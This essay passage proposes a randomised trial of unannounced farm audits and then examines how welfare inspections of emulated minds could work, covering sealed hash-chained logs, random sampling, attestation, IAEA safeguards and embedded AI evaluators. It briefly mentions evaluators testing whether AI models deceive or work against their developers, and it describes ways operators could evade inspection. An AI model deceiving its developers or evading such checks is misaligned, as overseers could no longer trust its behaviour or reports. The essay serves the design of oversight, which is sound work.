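A farm assurance scheme could test these explanations with audits it already carries out, by randomly giving half the farms due for a routine audit the usual notice and the other half none. It would have to vary the dates by several months in both groups, because a farmer who is always audited in March will start tidying in February. A third group with 48 hours' notice would show whether short-notice visits work better than ordinary appointments.

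In a randomised trial on farms, all audits would have to carry the normal penalties, unlike those in Denmark. The same assessors would check the same standards in every group. They would assess medicine books and training files separately, so that missing paperwork did not inflate the number of failures found at unannounced audits. They would also photograph what they found, so that someone who did not know which farms had notice could grade it. Farms that turned the assessor away would stay in their randomly assigned group, since leaving them out might remove the worst cases.

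Before the trial began, the scheme would publish one list of failings that a farmer can correct within days and another of failings that take longer. If unannounced visits found more failings than announced visits, but only from the first list, farmers given notice had probably used it to hide them. A similar increase in failings from both lists would suggest that the groups differed in some other way, or that assessors looked harder when they came unannounced.

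The number of farms a trial needs depends on the size of the effect it is meant to detect. If assessors find at least one quickly correctable failing at 25% of announced audits, the two main groups would need about 110 farms in total for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50% at unannounced ones. Detecting a rise to 30%, an increase of a fifth as in Las Vegas, would take about 2,500. RSPCA Assured carried out 3,965 assessments in 2024, so it could complete the larger trial in about a year, though making 1,250 visits without notice would mean some wasted journeys.

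The scheme could test whether low stakes explain the Danish result by telling a random share of farms in each group that their results would not affect certification, unless an assessor found animals in urgent need of help. If notice made a difference only on farms where the results counted, the Danish hospitals probably had too little reason to prepare. If notice made no difference on those farms either, selection would become the likelier explanation for much of the Finnish gap.

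Measuring deterrence would take a second stage. The scheme could tell a random half of its members that all their future audits would be unannounced, keep announcing audits to the rest, and then audit both groups unannounced a year later. Fewer failings in the first group would mean that the prospect of a surprise visit had improved conditions between audits.

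## Emulated minds: whether an inspection can be unannounced on the operator's computers

Surprise visits to farms, restaurants and hospitals can work because staff need time to change what an inspector will see. A computer's operator can change the conditions on it almost at once. This would be a serious problem for anyone checking the welfare of emulated minds (minds that run as detailed computer models of brains). The operator would also control nearly everything an inspector could observe.

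### A problem that has yet to arise

No emulation of a human brain exists, so nobody has inspected one. Neuroscientists have mapped the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells, but a human brain has about 86 billion. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably fewer than 5,000 even counting related work in neuroscience, hardware and software. The report does not cover ethics.

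In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) discuss the ethics of "digital minds", which would include emulations and possibly some AI systems. They present their proposals as tentative. They believe that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious. Others disagree, including the philosopher John Searle, who argued that running a program is not enough to produce a mind. If Bostrom and Shulman are right, an operator could mistreat emulated minds on a very large scale. They want society to prepare early to avoid "outcomes analogous to factory farming".

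Bostrom and Shulman argue for inspection because an outsider could see little of how a digital mind is treated. An owner could create a digital mind, imprison it, copy it against its will, mistreat it or kill it inside a single computer. They conclude that digital minds may need something like child protection services. They also think society must be able to govern any hardware that could house such minds, including privately owned computers.

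They suggest that the inspector could itself be a digital mind. It would have full access to the owner's hardware, report whether anything criminal was happening, and then discard its memories of the inspection so the owner's legitimate secrets did not leak. Its source code could be public, so everyone could check how it worked. They add that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

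This would deal with an objection operators would certainly raise, that inspectors might carry off trade secrets. But Bostrom and Shulman leave open whether the owner would know when the inspector was coming. Even an inspector with full access would perceive the minds only through the owner's machine.

### What "unannounced" requires

An inspection is truly unannounced only if the operator cannot predict when it will happen, cannot change conditions between learning of it and the inspector observing them, and cannot choose what the inspector sees.

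An operator could predict the visit no more easily than a farmer could. An inspector could pick a date at random, and might find it easier to vary the timing than on a farm, because computers run all night and have no pasture season.

Preventing last-minute changes is much harder. Farm inspectors can rely on physical changes taking time, since nobody can heal a lame herd during an hour's wait at the gate. On a computer, the inspector's request arrives through the operator's own network and software, so the operator's systems receive it before the inspector sees anything and can change conditions as fast as the machines run. Correction time could fall to almost nothing for every kind of failing, including those a farmer could never hide.

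The speed of emulations causes a further problem. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a mind's subjective time is proportional to the speed of the computation, so an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a biological brain would live through nearly six weeks in one hour. A long period of suffering could begin and end in one morning, and an inspector who came that afternoon might find no trace of it.

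Choosing what to look at also helps an inspector less on a computer. A farm assessor can open a door that the farmer would rather keep shut, but someone at a screen sees only what the software displays. A product that behaves differently under inspection is a realistic concern, since Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software produced lower emissions in official tests than on the road.

An inspector could still arrive at the data centre without warning, count the computers and measure how much electricity they used. But the visit would reveal almost nothing about the minds' welfare, because a rack of processors looks the same whether the minds running on it are content or in agony.

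However, unlike a farm, a computer can record everything it does. An inspector of emulated minds might be able to read a full record of an earlier day, whereas a farm assessor cannot go back and see what the troughs looked like last Tuesday.

### Sealing the record and sampling it later

The law could require operators to keep an hourly record of each mind's surroundings, requests and any signs of distress, and of every change the operator made to it. The operator could keep these records private, but would have to seal each one as soon as the hour ended.

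Sealing relies on a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the whole record. Changing a single letter of the record produces a different hash, and with a sound method nobody can feasibly construct another record with the same hash. The operator immediately sends the hash to an outside body. Each hour's hash also incorporates the previous hour's, so if anyone later removed or inserted an hour, the hashes after it would no longer match those the outside body holds.

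Months later, the inspector picks some hours at random and asks the operator for the full records, then recalculates their hashes and compares them with those the outside body holds. The operator knows about the inspection by then, but the notice does no harm because those hours are over and the operator can no longer change the records without detection.

The draw must come after the outside body has received the hashes, because an operator who knew beforehand which hours the inspector would read would need to behave well only in those. The draw should also use a source that neither side controls, such as a public lottery, so that the operator cannot accuse the inspector of picking the worst hours. If the operator fails to produce the records for a drawn hour, the inspector should count that as a failing, for the same reason that a farm should not benefit from turning an assessor away.

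A fairly small sample can be enough. If 5% of the recorded hours breach the standard, the chance that 60 randomly drawn hours are all clean is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so the inspector will find at least one breach about 95% of the time. This holds whether the operator has recorded ten thousand hours or ten million, provided the records are true and complete and the inspector recognises any breach in the sample. An inspector who recognised only half of the breaches would find one 78% of the time.

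| Share of recorded hours that breach the standard | Chance that 60 random hours include a breach | Random hours needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Over 99.9% | 14 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

The bottom row matters if an operator treats most minds well and a few terribly. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 minds and mistreats one of them all the time. Only 0.1% of the hours are bad, so a random sample of 60 hours would probably miss them. Reading one hour from each mind would be certain to catch the mistreatment. Farm schemes face the same choice between checking the whole herd briefly and studying a few animals closely.

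The inspector also has to decide what counts as an hour. Suppose 99 minds run at normal speed and one runs 100 times faster. If the inspector samples by clock hours, 1% of the samples will come from the fast mind, although it has about half of all the experience. Bostrom and Shulman argue that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, so identical copies should count separately. The inspector would therefore need to sample by hours of experience and count every copy.

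### What a seal cannot prove

A hash shows that nobody has altered a record since the operator sealed it, but not that the record was true in the first place. Similarly, keeping a farm medicine book secure does not make its entries accurate.

Missing records are a separate danger. If every computer has to produce a sealed entry for every hour, a gap will be obvious. But a computer the operator never declared produces no entries, so it leaves no gap. Suppose 5% of all hours are bad, but four-fifths of those never enter the record. The share of bad hours in the record then falls to about 1%, and a sample of 60 hours has only a 47% chance of including one. If no bad hours enter the record, no sample will find them.

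The operator's own software would normally write the records, so a sealed record is no more reliable than that software. Inspectors would need independent evidence of which program wrote the records, and remote attestation is meant to provide it.

### Attestation

Remote attestation uses a secure chip inside the computer. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key that is supposed never to leave it. As the computer starts, the chip calculates a hash of the software that is loading. An inspector anywhere can then send the computer a fresh random number, and the chip returns a signed statement containing the number and the hash. The random number shows that the statement is new, the signature shows that it came from a genuine chip, and the hash identifies the software.

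Attestation could make sealed records much more credible. If the inspectors have approved a recording program, attestation gives them evidence that the computer is running that program and not another version. They can request this evidence at any time without sending anyone to the site.

Inspectors would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's ability to withstand tampering by an operator with constant physical access to it. Someone must also have read the approved software closely enough to know what it does, because attestation identifies a program but does not establish that it is harmless or free of mistakes. The same approved emulation software could give a mind pleasant or dreadful experiences, depending on what the operator fed into it.

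It is also hard to decide who should write the recording program. Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar problem with "treaty bots", AI systems that two distrustful parties would rely on to enforce an agreement. The parties could build the bot together, but the more skilled one might hide a flaw that the other could not find. Alternatively, the less skilled party could design it and the more skilled party could inspect it. Applied to emulated minds, this suggests that the inspectorate should write the recorder and the operator should check it for leaks of trade secrets. The arrangement fails if the inspectorate lacks the skill to write a good recorder, which is a real possibility if operators pay programmers better.

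### Sealed instruments at uranium plants

Nuclear inspectors already combine unannounced access with instruments that monitor the site while they are away. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. At uranium enrichment plants, its inspectors can request "limited frequency unannounced access" to the centrifuge halls to confirm that nobody has rearranged the equipment.

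During an unannounced inspection of Iran's Fordow plant in January 2023, inspectors found two groups of centrifuges connected in a way that differed substantially from what Iran had declared. Gulf News' *UN starts stricter checks after Iran boosts nuclear enrichment* reported the details from a confidential IAEA report seen by the news agency AFP. Surprise helped because the pipes between centrifuges are physical objects, and an inspector who gets into the hall soon enough can see how they are connected.

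The IAEA also bases the timing of its inspections on a physical delay, its estimate of how long a state would need to convert diverted nuclear material for use in a weapon. It sets target times for detecting a diversion, which help determine how often inspectors visit, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2025) warned that the longer a stock of nuclear material goes unverified, the greater the risk that the agency cannot give any assurance about it. The delay resembles correction time, but it measures how quickly something can go wrong rather than how quickly someone can put it right. For emulated minds both times might be a few seconds, which is too short for any schedule of visits and would require continuous recording.

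In *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016) want more monitoring done by instruments, so that inspections depend more on measurements and less on a schedule. One device fits around a pipe and measures the enrichment of the uranium gas inside. Its pressure sensors are in an enclosure that reveals tampering. The IAEA had begun to install such monitors by 2016, and a large plant would need about 24.

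A second type of instrument weighs the cylinders that feed uranium into the plant and collect its output. Goldston and colleagues point out that these scales are not fully independent, because inspectors would share them with the operator. They recommend developing flow meters that the IAEA could place under its own seal. A log that the operator's software writes about an emulated mind would have the same weakness as the shared scales. For the log to be as independent as the pipe monitor, inspectors would have to own and seal the recorder themselves.

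An important difference is that uranium emits radiation that a detector outside the pipe can pick up regardless of the plant owner's wishes, while suffering in an emulated mind would emit no such signal. An independent electricity meter could show that a computer was working hard, but not what it was computing, so the recorder would have to read data from inside the machine.

Inspectors could still check that totals add up, as nuclear inspectors do when they compare the uranium entering an enrichment plant with the uranium leaving it. At a data centre, inspectors could compare the computing time in the sealed records with the number of processors and the electricity used. A large discrepancy would suggest that some computing had gone unrecorded, even if it did not reveal what the computers had been doing.

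That check covers only the sites an inspector knows about. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had built an undeclared nuclear programme alongside its declared one, and the IAEA later gained wider powers to demand information and visit suspicious locations. Nobody yet knows how much hardware an emulated human mind would need. If it needed a whole data centre, the power supply would be hard to hide, but a mind that could run on a single office computer would be far harder to find.

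Goldston and colleagues also insist that unattended instruments must have extremely low false-alarm rates, because each alarm may lead to an expensive inspection. An operator with 1,000 minds would produce 24,000 hourly records a day. Even if software wrongly flagged only one record in 10,000, inspectors would get two or three false alarms a day from that operator alone.

Operators might accept sealed instruments more readily if they got something in return. For example, enrichment plants could ship their product without waiting for an inspector to check it. An operator of emulated minds might similarly prefer a sealed recorder to visits that interrupted its work.

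All of this depends on the inspectors getting in. In February 2026 the IAEA reported that Iran had never given it access to one of the country's four declared enrichment plants, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* (2026). The agency could express concern but could not force entry. An inspectorate for emulated minds would have a better chance of getting in if it worked under national law, with courts that could fine an operator or order access.

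### Putting the minds on someone else's computers

An independent company could own and run the computers and rent them to the operator. An inspector would then contact that company, and the operator need not learn of the inspection until it was over. Of all the substitutes, this comes closest to an ordinary unannounced visit, because the operator, who might want to change something, would not run the computers on which the change would have to be made.

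An unannounced inspection through the host works only if the host can see inside the minds' software. If the tenant encrypted everything, the host could see no more of the minds than an electricity company can. This is one way cryptography could make hiding easier, as Bostrom and Shulman expect. The contract or the law would have to give inspectors access that the tenant could not block or monitor.

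The host must also be independent in practice. Hosts that competed for operators' business, as certification bodies compete for farmers', would have a reason to be discreet about inspections or to warn a good customer. A host that the inspectorate appointed and funded through a levy would have less reason to do either.

Independent hosting also creates risks for the minds. Bostrom and Shulman argue that in a largely digital society a security breach could amount to mass murder, and pirating a digital mind's software to kidnapping. A host with minds from dozens of operators would be an attractive target, as would any access route it kept open for inspectors. Moving minds to a host might protect them from a cruel operator but expose them to criminals, so whether the move benefits them depends on which danger is greater.

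### Inspectors who never leave

Another way to avoid giving notice is to have inspectors on site all the time. Supervisors of the largest banks work like this, and two AI companies have begun something similar. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR.

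Both programmes concern safety, such as whether a model might work against its developers and whether the company's safeguards would catch it. Neither covers the models' welfare, but both provide early evidence of what outsiders can learn when a company lets them stay.

Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that Anthropic defined beforehand, such as customer data and model design. METR may say publicly whether it considers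 a redaction justified.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower and shorter. A team of six from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will work inside the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Another assessor will stay for six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). In some ways these stays are long announced visits, because the company knows when the assessors will arrive and leave. However, keeping up appearances for six weeks is much harder than tidying a farm for one morning.

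Assessors' freedom to choose what they examine also varies. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run, the company's largest of its kind so far, and METR sets its own priorities within that run. A comparable farm assessor could choose what to inspect, but only in one building. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements and the choice of assessors, but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

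Assessors' freedom to publish matters as much as their access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR still published its main conclusions and described the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

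A committee of British MPs then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply the unredacted report because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". An inspector of emulated minds would meet the same objection, as well as a privacy objection that does not arise at an AI company, because the records would contain the minds' private lives. The public would have to take much of what the inspector said on trust.

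Critics doubt that METR deserves that much trust. In September 2026, before Anthropic published the terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and was too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that hosted some of those employees. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess, but this rule does not cover friendships.

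For emulated minds, the most serious complaint is that the inspectors' authority can be revoked. A company that invites inspectors in can also ask them to leave, perhaps just when they find a problem. Swiss veterinary inspectors have a legal right to enter a farm, and resident inspectors of emulated minds would need a similar legal right to stay.

They would also have to rely on sampling and software for most of the checking, and spend their own time on whatever looked odd. Six people who each watched for eight hours a day would cover only 48 of the 24,000 hours that 1,000 minds live through in a day at normal speed, or 0.2%.

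### People who already know

An operator's employees may know things that no inspector has thought to ask about. If the law protected them from dismissal and gave them an outside body to report to, an operator could never be sure that a cruel practice would stay secret. This would have a similar effect to an undercover worker on a farm.

Whistleblowing depends on somebody noticing mistreatment, caring about it and being willing to take the risk of reporting it. A dairy farm needs people among the cows every day, whereas a data centre may run with few staff, most of whom look after the cooling and hardware and never encounter an emulated mind. When fewer people know about a practice, the operator can also more easily work out who reported it.

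Outside assessors can lower the risk by talking to staff, but rules may limit their use of what they hear. Apollo Research cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule reasonably keeps rumours out of published reports, but a welfare inspectorate would also need a confidential channel so that it could act on a tip without first asking the employer.

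Sealed records would make tips about mistreatment far more useful than they are on farms, where a later visit can seldom confirm a reported beating. If an engineer reported mistreatment on a particular night, the inspector could check the sealed records for those hours. The records might confirm the report, clear the operator or turn out to be missing.

### Asking the minds

An emulated human, unlike a cow, could tell an inspector how it had been treated. It could describe any hours it remembered, including those no inspector had sampled. Emulated animals could not give this kind of evidence, and they may well be created first because animal brains are smaller.

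The inspector would have to be sure that the mind was answering freely. A mind that lives on the operator's computers cannot leave them to talk in private, and it may fear what will happen after the inspector has gone. An independent host could provide a protected channel for the interview, but the mind would return to the operator afterwards unless the law allowed it to leave.

The operator might also have shaped the mind's opinions. Bostrom and Shulman expect that people will be able to reprogram a digital mind's goals and rewards. They warn that consent can be "engineered", and argue that nobody should create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation. A mind saying it is content is therefore weak evidence that it is well treated. A complaint is stronger evidence of mistreatment, because an operator has little reason to create a mind that complains,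 though inspectors should still check the complaint against the record.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest guarding against unwanted changes to a mind by letting an earlier saved state of it approve or veto later modifications after seeing their effects. Inspectors could adapt this idea by having an outside body keep a copy of the mind from before the operator began to use it, show that copy how its later self was living, and ask for its opinion. But running the copy would create a second mind with its own interests, and the inspectorate would have to decide what it owed that mind after the interview.

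### Whether surprise is possible at all

Arguably, an inspection on an operator's computers cannot be a surprise, even in principle. Anything the inspector observes is computed on the operator's machine, which must receive the request before it can answer. A computer could also, in principle, produce records and signed statements of events that never happened. By contrast, a cow's swollen hock exists whether or not the farmer wants an assessor to see it.

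This argument is correct for a live visit to computers that the operator controls completely. Even if the inspectors arrived unannounced, the operator's software would still determine what appeared on the screen. Shortening the notice from 28 days to 48 hours, or from 48 hours to none, makes a difference on farms but would make almost none here.

The other view is that inspectors come unannounced to get evidence that nobody has prepared for them, and that they can get such evidence in other ways. They would learn more about ordinary conditions from sixty hours chosen at random from a year's sealed records than from one afternoon on site. If the operator could not predict which hours they would read, it would also have a reason to treat the minds properly at all times, which is the deterrent effect that farm schemes hope for from surprise visits.

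This second view is more convincing, but it requires someone other than the operator to control when the record begins, whether by sealing the recorder, securing the chip or owning the computers. That control must be in place before the first mind runs. Otherwise inspectors have no reliable record of the early period and no firm basis for trusting later records. So an inspection of emulated minds cannot be unannounced while the operator alone controls the computers. If the law removes part of that control in advance, inspectors can get the evidence a surprise visit is meant to provide, and for far more of the year.

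Combining methods would help most if they did not share a weakness. Suppose two safeguards each miss a serious problem 30% of the time. If they fail independently, both will miss it only 9% of the time, but if both rely on the same flawed chip, the figure could remain at 30%. Sealed records and attestation might well depend on one manufacturer, while a whistleblower or a testifying mind does not, so combining human and technical evidence would be more useful than combining two technical systems.

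Engineers could test much of this before anyone emulates a human brain. They could install sealed recorders on computers that run ordinary software, have one team plant a known number of breaches in a year's activity, and have another team look for them in randomly chosen hours. The share of breaches found would be the first measured detection rate for this kind of inspection.
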